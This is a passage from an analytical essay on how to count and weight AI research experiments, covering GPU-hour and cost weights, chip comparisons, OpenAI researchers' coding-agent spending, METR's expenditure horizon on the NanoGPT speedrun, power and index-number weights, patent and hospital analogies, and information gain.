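| GPU-hours per run | 83 | 41.5 |
| Runs per month | 100 | 200 |
| Count weighted by current GPU-hours | 8,300 | 8,300 |
| Count weighted by GPU-hours before the rewrite | 8,300 | 16,600 |

With fixed weights, the company's throughput doubles, as it should. The weighted count still rises when the company buys more chips, but the analyst can divide it by the growth in hardware to get the growth in experiments per unit of hardware. With current weights, the same division would leave only changes in idle time.

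Fixed weights also reduce the credit given for wasted compute, because a run with inefficient code gets the standard weight for its type however many hours it takes.

The drawback is that someone has to find out how much compute each kind of experiment would have needed in the base year. This is fairly easy for routine training runs, since the company can keep an old copy of its training code and time it occasionally. If the method has improved, the analyst has to define the experiment by its result, such as reaching a certain accuracy, and estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to get there. For a result near the frontier, nobody will have run the old method at that scale, so the weight is an extrapolation. Some experiments didn't exist in the base year. A company could update the base every year and link the growth rates, as statistical offices often do, but it would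 have to repeat the measurements each time.

Fixed weights don't show who made the research more efficient. The news site The Decoder reported that software optimisations alone had doubled the throughput of Nvidia's chips in an industry benchmark. A developer that installed such an update would record a real gain in throughput that its own AI systems did not cause.

### Comparing chips by more than peak speed

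Choosing a reference year also means choosing a reference chip, and FLOP per second is a poor basis for converting between chips when experiments generate a lot of text. The think tank IFP explains that the H100 and the newer H200 contain the same processor, but the H200 has more and better memory, which makes it faster at running trained models. Converting by FLOP per second would treat the two chips as identical.

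Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP. (*Inference* means running a trained model to produce output.) Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarises the results. For the work AI agents do, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The wiring between chips also affects capacity. The GB300 in groups of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the B300 in groups of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon.

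Suppose one experiment uses ten GB300-hours for training and another uses ten for agents that write and test code. Converted by FLOP, each counts as 25 H100-hours. The agent experiment would count as 250 under Epoch AI's index, so a company that moved its research from training towards agents could appear to do research up to ten times faster without using more chips. The choice of measure also affects estimates of the whole industry's growth. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that 4.6-fold growth with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute.

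Converting by FLOP can also overstate hardware improvement for work that depends on memory bandwidth. It would have done so in the period covered by Epoch AI's older hardware report, which found that computing speed had doubled every 2.3 years but memory bandwidth only every 4.1 years.

Even within one type of work, a chip's output depends on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies cites results in which Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and about 800 with five. A researcher who watches a few agents closely therefore gets far fewer tokens per second from the same hardware than one who generates thousands of samples overnight.

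A developer converting its GPU-hours should probably use separate factors for training and generation, and publish both. The data for this is improving. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers in Edinburgh and London, tests chips on realistic agent tasks and shows which hardware suits which work instead of giving a single ranking. It also separates the time a model spends computing from the time it spends waiting for tools, such as a program it has called. In agent experiments, that waiting adds to the gap between allocated and busy GPU-hours.

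## Weighting by money

GPU-hours measure the hardware an experiment uses but leave out the work of the person or AI agent that set it up. Money can cover all of these, since each has a price. If an experiment uses *g* GPU-hours at a price *p*, *a* dollars' worth of an AI agent's tokens, and *h* hours of human work at a wage *w*, its full cost is

*c* = *pg* + *a* + *wh*.

Weighting experiments in proportion to their cost, *c*, gives a $2,000 experiment 100 times the weight of a $20 one, whether the money was spent on chips, tokens or salaries.

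### The same result at different costs

In an invented example, a test needs one GPU-hour, which costs $2. An agent that writes the code and reads the result uses $20 of tokens. A researcher who earns $150 an hour would take an hour to do the same work.

| Who does the work | Hardware | Tokens | Labour | Full cost | Results per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $2 | $20 | $0 | $22 | 45 |
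| Researcher | $2 | $0 | $150 | $152 | 6.6 |

Weighting by full cost counts the researcher's version about seven times as much as the agent's, although both give the same result. If a company handed all such tests to agents, its weighted output would fall by 86 percent. Cost works much better as a denominator, because the company can compare results per dollar to find which version is better value.

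The relative cost gap between the two versions shrinks as runs get larger. If the test needed 1,000 GPU-hours and no extra work, it would cost $2,020 with the agent and $2,150 with the researcher, a difference of 6 percent. A full-cost weight therefore behaves like a raw count for small experiments, where most of the cost is setup, and like GPU-hours for large ones. Hardware makes up more than half the cost above 75 GPU-hours if the researcher does the work, and above 10 if the agent does. As a company moves to agents, its large experiments gain weight relative to its small ones, even if it keeps running the same experiments.

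If each experiment is weighted by its cost, the weighted count equals the research budget, just as weighting experiments linearly by compute gives total compute. A pay rise for the research staff would therefore count as more research.

The mix of costs also varies between projects. SkyPilot's agent used about $256 of chip time, at $2 an hour, and $9 of tokens. Tokens were therefore 3 percent of its total cost, compared with 91 percent for the agent in the example.

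### List price, internal cost and opportunity cost

A developer that owns its chips and models can price the same experiment in at least three ways. The *list price* is what an outside customer would pay. The *internal cost* is what the developer spends to supply the chip time or tokens. The *opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of those resources, which on a full cluster is the most valuable run that has to wait.

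OpenAI values its researchers' tokens at list price, the rate customers pay to use its models through its programming interface (API). Mink, who covered the figures for the newsletter The Rundown AI, notes that the company did not disclose its internal cost. If half the list price were profit margin, the $20 of tokens in the example would cost the developer $10, and the agent's version of the test would cost $12 instead of $22.

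Even the list price of a given job can vary severalfold. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer who ran 100 coding agents for a month. The bill was about $13,000 per agent, but would have been about $3,000 in an optimised setup. Weighting by cost would therefore make wasteful experiments count for more, as weighting by GPU-hours does.

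Opportunity cost depends on how busy the cluster is. A GPU-hour that would otherwise go unused on a quiet weekend costs almost nothing. During a busy week, the same hour might displace an experiment that the company values at $6, three times the rental price. OpenAI's Astra restrictions mostly shifted chips to other work, and the company concluded that "compute remains valuable and flexible". That suggests the opportunity cost of its research compute is well above zero, but not how far above, because the replacement experiments may have been worth much less than the ones they replaced.

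Tokens also have an opportunity cost, because the chips that run an agent could be running experiments. If one chip generates $10 of tokens an hour at list price, the agent in the example uses two GPU-hours to set up a test that takes one GPU-hour to run. A developer short of chips should count the test as three GPU-hours. If the developer could have sold those tokens to customers, the list price is a fair estimate of what it gave up.

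Opportunity cost is the right price to use when deciding which experiment to run next. It is hard to use in published statistics because outsiders cannot check what a company thinks its displaced experiments were worth. List prices are public, so they are more practical for comparing companies, as long as readers don't mistake them for what the companies spent.

### Current and constant prices

The rapid fall in the price of AI work also complicates comparisons across years. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token, at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March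 2025, with large differences between tasks.

*Current prices* are those of the year in which the experiment took place, and *constant prices* are those of one fixed year. Here is how they differ if the company from the example doubles its number of agent-run tests while the price of the tokens for each falls fivefold, from $20 to $4:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 100 | 200 | up 100% |
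| Total cost at current prices | $2,200 | $1,200 | down 45% |
| Total cost at year-1 prices | $2,200 | $4,400 | up 100% |

Weighting experiments at current prices makes the company seem to have cut its research almost in half. Using constant prices corrects this, much as using fixed GPU-hour weights corrects for code becoming more efficient.

Constant prices can exaggerate growth, however, because people use much more of something once it is cheap. If a researcher uses $600 of tokens a day and prices have fallen by a factor of five to ten in a year, the same tokens would have cost $3,000 to $6,000 a day at last year's prices. Hardly anyone would have bought that many. Using the old prices therefore overstates the value of many minor uses, such as having an agent check a run every few minutes.

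The choice of price index also matters. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on tests came from using more expensive models. A researcher who always switches to the newest model may pay the same price per token as before and get better work. An index of prices per token would miss that improvement, while an index of prices at equal performance would include it.

The correction is very large for older kinds of experiment. METR cites an estimate that, because of better algorithms, training a language model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, now takes around 700 times less compute. An experiment that trained such a model would now have about 1/700 of its 2019 weight by compute, and even less by cost, because compute has become cheaper.

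### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

The cost of an experiment now has to include tokens, which an analyst could have left out a few years ago. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents that starts near zero in February 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's November account, the median was $2,400 a day. The last column below gives these sums in GPU-hours, at the example's rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

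| 2026 | Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | GPU-hours the same money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| April | about $50 | 25 |
| June | about $150 | 75 |
| August | about $600 | 300 |
| October | $2,400 | 1,200 |

The October figure would pay for 50 chips per researcher, running around the clock. It is twice the $1,200 cost of an eight-hour day at $150 an hour, while the August figure was half that cost. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted a trend to the figures and found a recent doubling time of roughly a month.

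Some researchers use far more than the median. In the September account, the 90th percentile was above $7,000 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports use of up to $23,000 a day from the November account. This makes the median a poor guide to total cost. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day in August and the next 40 percent at least $600, the average was at least $940, even if everyone else used nothing.

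Growth in spending may understate growth in use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, an index of token prices fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. If the prices of the models that OpenAI's researchers used fell as fast, the fourfold rise in spending between June and August meant about an eightfold rise in tokens used. This correction is rough because the index covers many models, and researchers at a frontier company probably favour the newest and most expensive ones.

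We can't tell whether tokens now cost OpenAI more than experiments do unless the company publishes the value of its experiment compute on the same basis as its token bill. Large training runs could easily exceed that bill. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, quotes Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro as saying that compute cost his team far more than its employees did, but the remark doesn't separate agents from experiments. For small experiments, tokens can cost far more than hardware. If a researcher spends $2,400 on tokens and $20 on hardware in a day to run ten one-hour tests, tokens make up 99 percent of the combined cost. Weighting those tests by cost would mostly measure how heavily she uses agents.

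### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, a measure that uses cost as a denominator. An agent's expenditure horizon on a research problem is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget the agent achieves more, and with a larger one the human does.

*Metrics of model ability* (2026), a related METR note, describes each agent and each human by a function *s*(*x*), the score reached after spending *x* dollars. The expenditure horizon is then the budget *X* > 0 at which

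*s*(agent, *X*) = *s*(human, *X*).

According to the note, an agent's score is enough on its own if it barely changes with the agent's budget, but the measure has to take the budget into account if spending more keeps improving the score.

The horizon exists only if agents make quick progress at first and then level off sooner than people do. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples cheaply and then stalls, and sending it up the same tree again doesn't help. A human works more slowly but can reach more of the tree.

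METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate what this progress cost, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants about six of their records. The six records took about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8 percent faster, which works out to roughly 14 hours per 1 percent. Much of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and discussion. These estimates came to 10 hours per 1 percent, and METR raised them by 58 percent to match what the contestants had reported. That gave 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500 of labour per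 1 percent improvement.

The human figure leaves out computing costs, whereas METR counted both tokens and chips for the agents. The omission is fairly small, because each contestant had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, which would add roughly 5 to 15 percent to the cost of their labour. One of them said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve on a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026. Each model could use 32 H100s. METR re-ran the claimed improvements many times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that only look faster. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared in the re-runs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did best, making training about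 1.5 percent faster, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 1 percent. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a 4 percent speedup.

These runs show that raw counts and cost weights can both be poor measures of output. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program, mostly by adjusting settings, to achieve a 1 percent gain. Opus 4.8's gain would have cost about $3,750 in human labour, so if the agent used its full budget, a cost weight would credit it with 2.7 times that amount. The contest's maintainer rejected some of the changes as too brittle, which left about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's.

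The horizon is very sensitive to the estimate of human cost, as METR found when it tried two alternatives:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest cost the order of the two models reverses. The statistical range for METR's correction to the language model's estimates alone allows costs from about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1 percent. The estimates also exclude the work of outside researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed.

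METR also describes a related measure, the *cost saving*, which is closer to what an agent is worth to a company. The company uses the agent until another dollar spent on a human would achieve more, then switches to the human. If an agent finds a 1 percent improvement for $500 and nothing afterwards, its horizon is $2,500, but it saves the company $2,000. METR prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

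The agents' spending was probably inefficient. Experiments made up between 70 and 90 percent of the cost of most runs, since the agents had constant access to 32 chips and little reason to limit their use. METR expects that a better setup would lower the cost but not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents levelled off anyway. The starting program also contained some AI-made improvements, which left fewer easy gains for the next agent. However, a developer might have trained its model on this contest, which could inflate its results. In earlier runs from a 2024 record, METR found signs that the models had memorized later solutions, and it excluded those results.

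A more basic limitation is that METR compared agents working alone with humans working alone, while researchers at AI companies mostly work with agents. Agents with a small horizon could still help those researchers a lot. The method also needs a problem with a clear score, fairly steady progress and cheap tests. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes, but testing a change to the training of a frontier model may take millions of dollars of compute.

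If agents improve until their returns diminish no faster than people's, the two curves will no longer cross and the horizon will be undefined. METR suggests that evaluators could then measure agents the way it measured the contestants, by how many dollars they need for each further 1 percent.

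## Weights between a raw count and total compute

A raw count gives every experiment the same weight, whatever its size. With a linear weight, a few large experiments can make up most of the total. An analyst who finds both unreasonable can use a weight that rises less than proportionally with compute.

### Power weights

One way to build such a weight is to raise each experiment's compute to a power. If experiment *i* used *c*ᵢ GPU-hours, the power-weighted count is

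*W*(α) = Σ *c*ᵢᵅ,

where the exponent α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 every experiment gets a weight of 1, so *W* is the raw count. At α = 1 the weights are the GPU-hours themselves, and *W* is total compute. At α = 0.5 an experiment with 100 times the compute gets 10 times the weight.

One of the two researchers in the first section ran 1,000 experiments of one GPU-hour each, and the other ran a single ablation of 100,000 GPU-hours. The first scores 1,000 whatever the exponent α is, because 1 to any power is 1. The second scores 100,000ᵅ, or 10 to the power 5α. They tie when 5α = 3, so α = 0.6.

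| α | 1,000 one-hour experiments | One 100,000-hour ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 5,623 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

At α = 0.5, the first researcher did about three times as much as her colleague, but at α = 0.75, he did almost six times as much as her. The tie at α = 0.6 is specific to this example. If his ablation had used 10,000 GPU-hours, they would have tied at 0.75.

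The exponent matters just as much for real projects. In the ten-week log of Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, an estimated 19 long ImageNet runs made up 15 percent of the substantive runs and 84 percent of the compute. With α = 0.5, they would make up about half of the weighted total.

An exponent α between 0 and 1 has the faults of both extremes in a milder form. Splitting a ten-hour run into ten one-hour runs multiplies a raw count by 10, leaves total compute unchanged, and multiplies the score at α = 0.5 by 3.2. At the same exponent, inefficient code that doubles a run's GPU-hours raises its weight by 41 percent, compared with 100 percent under a linear weight. If AI halves the compute each run needs and researchers do twice as many runs, the score also rises by 41 percent, which is only partial credit for doing twice the work.

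The analyst also has to decide whether to apply the exponent to runs or to whole experiments. At α = 0.5, a sweep of 12 one-hour runs scores 12 if the analyst weights each run separately, but 3.5 if the analyst adds up the hours first. The two methods give the same score only when the weight is linear in compute (α = 1).

### Why logarithms depend on the unit

Taking logarithms is another common way to shrink a wide range of numbers, but the relative weights then depend on the unit of compute. If the weight is the base-10 logarithm of GPU-hours, an experiment that used 10 GPU-hours gets a weight of 1 and one that used 100,000 gets 5, so the larger counts five times as much. If the analyst records the same two experiments in GPU-seconds, their weights become 4.6 and 8.6, and the larger counts only 1.9 times as much.

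This happens because changing hours to seconds adds log 3,600 to every log weight, since log(3,600*c*) = log 3,600 + log *c*. With a power weight, the change multiplies every weight by 3,600ᵅ, since (3,600*c*)ᵅ = 3,600ᵅ × *c*ᵅ, and that factor cancels out of any ratio.

A logarithmic weight comes closer to a raw count as the unit of compute gets smaller. In the earlier comparison, the 100-billion-parameter model used 50,000 times as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger run counts 3.4 times as much by the logarithm of GPU-hours, but only 1.2 times as much by the logarithm of FLOP. Large units can produce zero or negative weights. The logarithm of one GPU-hour is zero, so the first researcher's 1,000 experiments would add nothing, and any shorter experiment would have a negative weight.

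An analyst can avoid zero and negative weights by using log(1 + *c*/*c*₀), where *c*₀ is a fixed reference size. But the choice of *c*₀ affects the weights as much as the choice of α does in a power weight. The 100,000-hour ablation counts as much as 17 one-hour experiments if *c*₀ is one GPU-hour, but only as much as 2.4 if *c*₀ is one GPU-second.

### Size bands

A company could also leave the weighting to its readers by publishing a separate count for each tenfold range of compute. For the two researchers, all but three of these bands are empty:

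| GPU-hours per experiment | First month | She runs 2,000 one-hour experiments | She runs 2,000 half-hour experiments | He runs two ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The raw count doubles in both the second and third columns of figures, but the bands show whether a researcher did more work or only shortened her experiments.

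If the count in every band grew by 20 to 50 percent, then the weighted total did too, whatever fixed weights are used. Readers need to agree on weights only when growth rates differ widely between bands.

If the bands are defined in hours, a company that buys chips three times as fast will see a 15-hour experiment take five hours and drop into a lower band, even though the research hasn't changed. Defining the bands in FLOP prevents this. But frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a FLOP band that held near-frontier experiments two years ago would now hold fairly small ones. Defining the bands as shares of frontier training compute would show how much of a company's work happens near the frontier.

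### Combining the bands into an index

Statistical offices have a standard set of formulas for combining counts of unlike things, which Diewert (2021) sets out in *Consumer Price Index Theory*. The formulas multiply quantities by prices and differ in which year's prices they use. For experiments, the number in each band takes the place of the quantity (*q*), and the GPU-hours that a typical experiment in the band needs take the place of the price (*w*). The subscript 0 marks the base period and 1 the current period:

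- Laspeyres index, with base-period weights: Σ *w*₀*q*₁ / Σ *w*₀*q*₀
- Paasche index, with current-period weights: Σ *w*₁*q*₁ / Σ *w*₁*q*₀
- Fisher index: the square root of Laspeyres × Paasche

Suppose a company runs small and large experiments, and an AI agent makes the code for the small ones four times as efficient. The company sorts experiments by the compute they would have needed in year 1, so that the small ones stay in the same band.

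| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| GPU-hours for each small experiment | 1 | 0.25 |
| Large experiments | 10 | 12 |
| GPU-hours for each large experiment | 100 | 100 |

The growth between the two years is then:

| Measure | Calculation | Year 2 / year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 4,012 / 1,010 | 3.97 |
| Laspeyres | (4,000 × 1 + 12 × 100) / (1,000 × 1 + 10 × 100) | 2.60 |
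| Fisher | √(2.60 × 1.76) | 2.14 |
| Paasche | (4,000 × 0.25 + 12 × 100) / (1,000 × 0.25 + 10 × 100) | 1.76 |
| Total GPU-hours | 2,200 / 2,000 | 1.10 |

The Laspeyres index is higher than the Paasche because the company ran many more of the experiments that had come to need little compute, and the Laspeyres index still weights them by the compute they needed before. According to Diewert, this is normal when buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper, and the two formulas are "equally plausible".

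Diewert argues for the Fisher index because it gives the same growth figure whichever year is the base. Working backwards from year 2 with the Laspeyres formula gives 1,250 / 2,200 = 0.57 for year 1, which implies growth by a factor of 1.76, whereas working forwards gives 2.60. The Fisher index gives 2.14 either way. Diewert reports that, among evenly weighted averages of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices that scale in proportion when both indices do, only the Fisher index passes this test.

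The reference-year weights described earlier produce a Laspeyres index. The company has to measure them only once, whereas a Paasche or Fisher index needs new weights every year. But old weights go out of date. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) found that fixed weights overstated economic growth in the years after the base year. In one quarter they showed the economy growing, while BEA's alternative, a *chained* index with regularly updated weights, showed it shrinking. Steindel's *Chain-weighting* gives the "spectacular fall in computer prices" as a particular reason for BEA's switch to chained weights. The compute needed for a given experiment can also fall quickly, so base-year weights for AI research would probably soon be out of date.

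These formulas account for weights that change over time, but they don't show whether compute is the right weight. The Laspeyres index counts a large experiment as 100 small ones because a large experiment used 100 times as much compute in year 1. If the company weighted experiments by the square root of compute instead, a large experiment would count as 10 small ones, and the index would rise from 2.60 to 3.75.

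### The effective number of experiments

Whatever weight a company chooses, readers should know whether one experiment accounts for most of the total. A concentration statistic called the *effective number* can tell them:

*N*ₑ = (Σ *c*ᵢ)² / Σ *c*ᵢ².

If *n* experiments all use the same compute, *N*ₑ equals *n*. If one of them uses nearly all the compute, *N*ₑ is close to 1. Ecologists use the same formula to describe how evenly a habitat's animals are spread across species, and political scientists use it to count parties. The effective number of ideas in the second section is a similar measure, but its formula gives rare items more influence.

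The two researchers together ran 1,001 experiments, but one run used almost all the compute, so the effective number is *N*ₑ = 101,000² / (1,000 × 1² + 100,000²) = 1.02. The ten-week agent log contains about 130 substantive runs, and their estimated sizes give an effective number of at most 23.

The effective number of experiments helps show whether a change in a compute-weighted total reflects a change in the pace of research. Suppose two companies each use 100,000 GPU-hours in a quarter. One runs 100 experiments of 1,000 GPU-hours each, for an effective number of 100. The other uses 90,000 GPU-hours on one experiment and divides the rest equally among 100 small ones, for an effective number of 1.2. If the second company repeats only its small experiments next quarter, its total will fall by 90 percent, but that fall would be weak evidence that its research has slowed.

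The effective number does not itself measure output, because it can fall when more research is done. It would have been 1,000 if the first researcher had worked alone, but adding her colleague's ablation lowers it to 1.02.

### Patents weighted by citations

Economists who study innovation have had a similar problem for decades. Patents are an easy measure of inventive output to count, but most are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. *A Penny for Your Quotes* (Trajtenberg, 1990) tested whether weighting patents by how often later patents cite them gives a better measure.

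He collected all 456 US patents on computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, from the start of the field through 1986. He also had independent estimates, from an earlier study, of the value of each year's new scanners. These estimates measured how much buyers gained from having the new models available as well as the old ones, based on the scanners' prices, features and sales.

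Inventors applied for 21 of the patents in 1974 and 115 in 1977, but the total value of each year's innovations fell from about $6.9 billion to about $1 billion, in 1982 dollars. The number of patents rose with research spending, which grew from $23 million to $80 million.

Trajtenberg then gave each patent a weight of 1 + *C*ᵅ, where *C* is the number of citations it received, and looked for the exponent that best matched the value estimates over ten years. These are the correlations for patents held by scanner manufacturers, with a three-month lag:

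| Weight | Correlation with gain per buyer | Correlation with total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| α = 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Best α | 0.81 (α = 1.3) | 0.78 (α = 1.1) |

Weighting does much better than a simple count, but the data give only a rough estimate of the exponent. For gain per buyer, exponents of 1.2 and 1.4 did almost as well as 1.3. The best value could easily be different elsewhere, because the exponent was chosen and judged on the same ten yearly observations from one industry.

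Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg later tested the idea on more data in *Market Value and Patent Citations*, comparing patents with the stock-market value of over 4,800 US manufacturing firms. Citation-weighted patents matched market value better than plain counts, mainly because investors put a high value on firms with very highly cited patents. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018) used the text of patents instead of citations. They treated a patent as significant if it differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. This measure predicted citations and correlated strongly with market value.

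Neither of Trajtenberg's exponents applies to compute. Citations accumulate after an invention, as other people find it useful, whereas researchers decide how much compute to use before they know the result. Compute is closer to the research spending in his study, which peaked two years after the most valuable innovations. A closer equivalent to citations would be the number of later experiments that build on a change. A company might be able to recover that number from its code history, but it would have to wait for those experiments to be run.

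### Hospital cases weighted by cost

Hospitals also produce unequal units of output. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, sorts hospital patients into diagnosis-related groups and weights each group by the typical cost of treatment. AAMC's *Further Explanation of Case Mix Index (CMI)* (2009) lists a weight of 9.60 for a lung transplant and 0.53 for chest pain, so one transplant counts as much as about 18 cases of chest pain. A hospital's *case-mix index* is the average weight of its patients.

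Pettengill and Vertrees (1982), in *Reliability and validity in hospital case-mix measurement*, calculated the index for 5,576 hospitals and tested it against actual costs. If the weights are right, a hospital with a 10 percent higher index should have about 10 percent higher costs per case, other things being equal, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 on the index. Pettengill and Vertrees found an exponent of 1.08, which Wagner and Draper (1984), in *Acute physiology and chronic health evaluation (APACHE II) and Medicare reimbursement*, describe as not significantly different from 1.

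An exponent above 1 would mean that the weights were too close together, with expensive cases weighted too low and cheap ones too high. Thorpe, Cretin and Keeler tested for this in *Are the diagnosis-related group case weights compressed?*, using data on about 5,000 hospitals. When they controlled only for the main factors in Medicare's payment formula, the exponent was 1.24. When they added the hospital's region and number of beds, it fell to 1.02, mostly because of beds. They could not tell what the number of beds was a proxy for. Larger hospitals might treat sicker patients within each group, which Medicare would want to pay for, or they might be less efficient, which it would not.

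A hospital with an index of 1.5 would have a corrected index of 1.62 with the exponent of 1.24, but 1.52 with the exponent of 1.04 from the most complete model. Medicare pays in proportion to the index, so the choice of control variables alone would change the hospital's payments by almost 7 percent.

Cost was a sensible criterion because Medicare needed the weights to set payments, but it would have been a poor measure of how ill patients were. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, notes in *Design and Development of the Diagnosis Related Group (DRGs)* that terminal cancer patients are very ill but generally need little hospital care beyond basic nursing.

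The UK's Office for National Statistics measures healthcare output mainly with a Laspeyres index that weights each activity by its unit cost. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) describes a problem with these weights. When a hospital starts doing simple knee replacements as day surgery instead of keeping patients overnight, the patients get the same treatment for less money, but the hospital's measured output falls. This is the efficiency paradox described in the section on GPU-hours.

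The review recommended giving equivalent treatments the same weight, based on their average cost, regardless of how hospitals deliver them. A developer could do this for experiments that answer the same question in different ways. If half of a developer's data-filter tests take 100 GPU-hours each and the other half use a newer method that takes 10, every test would count as 55 GPU-hours. Switching the remaining tests to the newer method would leave measured output unchanged and free up compute for other work.

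The review also warns that cost weights undervalue preventive care, which is usually cheap but spares people later treatment. Any weight based on an experiment's own compute likewise undervalues a two-hour test that stops a company from wasting 100,000 GPU-hours on a flawed ablation.

When hospitals' payments depend on a weighted count, the payments can also change how hospitals record their cases. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991) studied a 3.3 percent rise in Medicare's average case-mix index between 1987 and 1988, which added $1.5 billion to hospital payments. Only half of the rise came from patients who needed more resources, and the rest came from changes in how hospitals coded and administered their cases. If regulators attached consequences to a weighted count of experiments, developers would have a similar reason to reclassify their runs.

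### Choosing an exponent

The patent and hospital researchers could test their weights against something outside the count, such as the gains to scanner buyers or the costs of treatment. A developer choosing α also needs an outside criterion, because *W*(α) can be calculated for any value of α. The criterion depends on what the count is for. Diewert quotes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1888 that "there are as many kinds of average as there are purposes". α = 1 is right by definition for predicting how much hardware a research group will need, but measuring research progress requires checking the weights against some record of what the experiments achieved.

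The company could count an experiment as successful if it led to a change adopted in the main training run. Suppose one in 1,000 of its 10-hour experiments succeeded, compared with one in 100 of its 1,000-hour experiments. The larger experiments used 100 times the compute and were 10 times as likely to succeed, which gives α = 0.5, because 100 to the power 0.5 is 10. A company with thousands of experiments on record would have far more data for estimating α than the scanner study, which had ten yearly observations.

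But the estimate could be misleading in the same way as the hospital exponents. Researchers usually run a large experiment only on an idea that has passed several small ones, so some of the large experiment's higher success rate is due to the earlier tests. An analyst who compared only ideas that had passed the same number of earlier tests might get a much lower exponent. Measuring success by adoption also leaves out the value of an experiment that rules an idea out, even if its result saves the company a great deal of compute.

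## How much information a run provides

An experiment that rules an idea out can teach researchers as much as one that confirms it. To credit both, an analyst could weight each experiment by how much it reduces the researchers' uncertainty. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) uses Claude Shannon's information theory to define such a weight.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

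The definition starts from *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain someone is. For a question with several possible answers, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the person gives to answer *i*. The unit is the bit. Someone who thinks a yes-or-no question could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and someone who is certain of the answer has an entropy of 0. The *information gain* of an experiment is the expected reduction in entropy, averaged over the results that the experiment might produce.

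Suppose the researcher with the duplicate filter thinks the filter has a 50 percent chance of helping at frontier scale. She plans a small test that will move her estimate to either 80 or 20 percent. Either result will reduce her entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the information gain is 0.28 bits.

The definition uses an average because a single result can make people less certain. If a test moves someone from 90 percent to 50 percent confidence in a hypothesis, their entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, although they have learned something important. The average gain over all possible results is never negative.

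Information gain doesn't depend on the size of the experiment. If a researcher is already 99 percent sure that a method works at scale, a test that settles the question provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, whether it takes one GPU-hour or 100,000.

The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes two properties of information gain that matter for counting experiments. An analyst can define information gain for almost any unknown quantity, such as a model's future performance or the best value of a setting, so a company has to say what it wants to learn about. Also, if researchers update their beliefs fully after each run, the expected gains from the individual runs sum to the expected gain from the whole series.

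### Whether the result would change a decision

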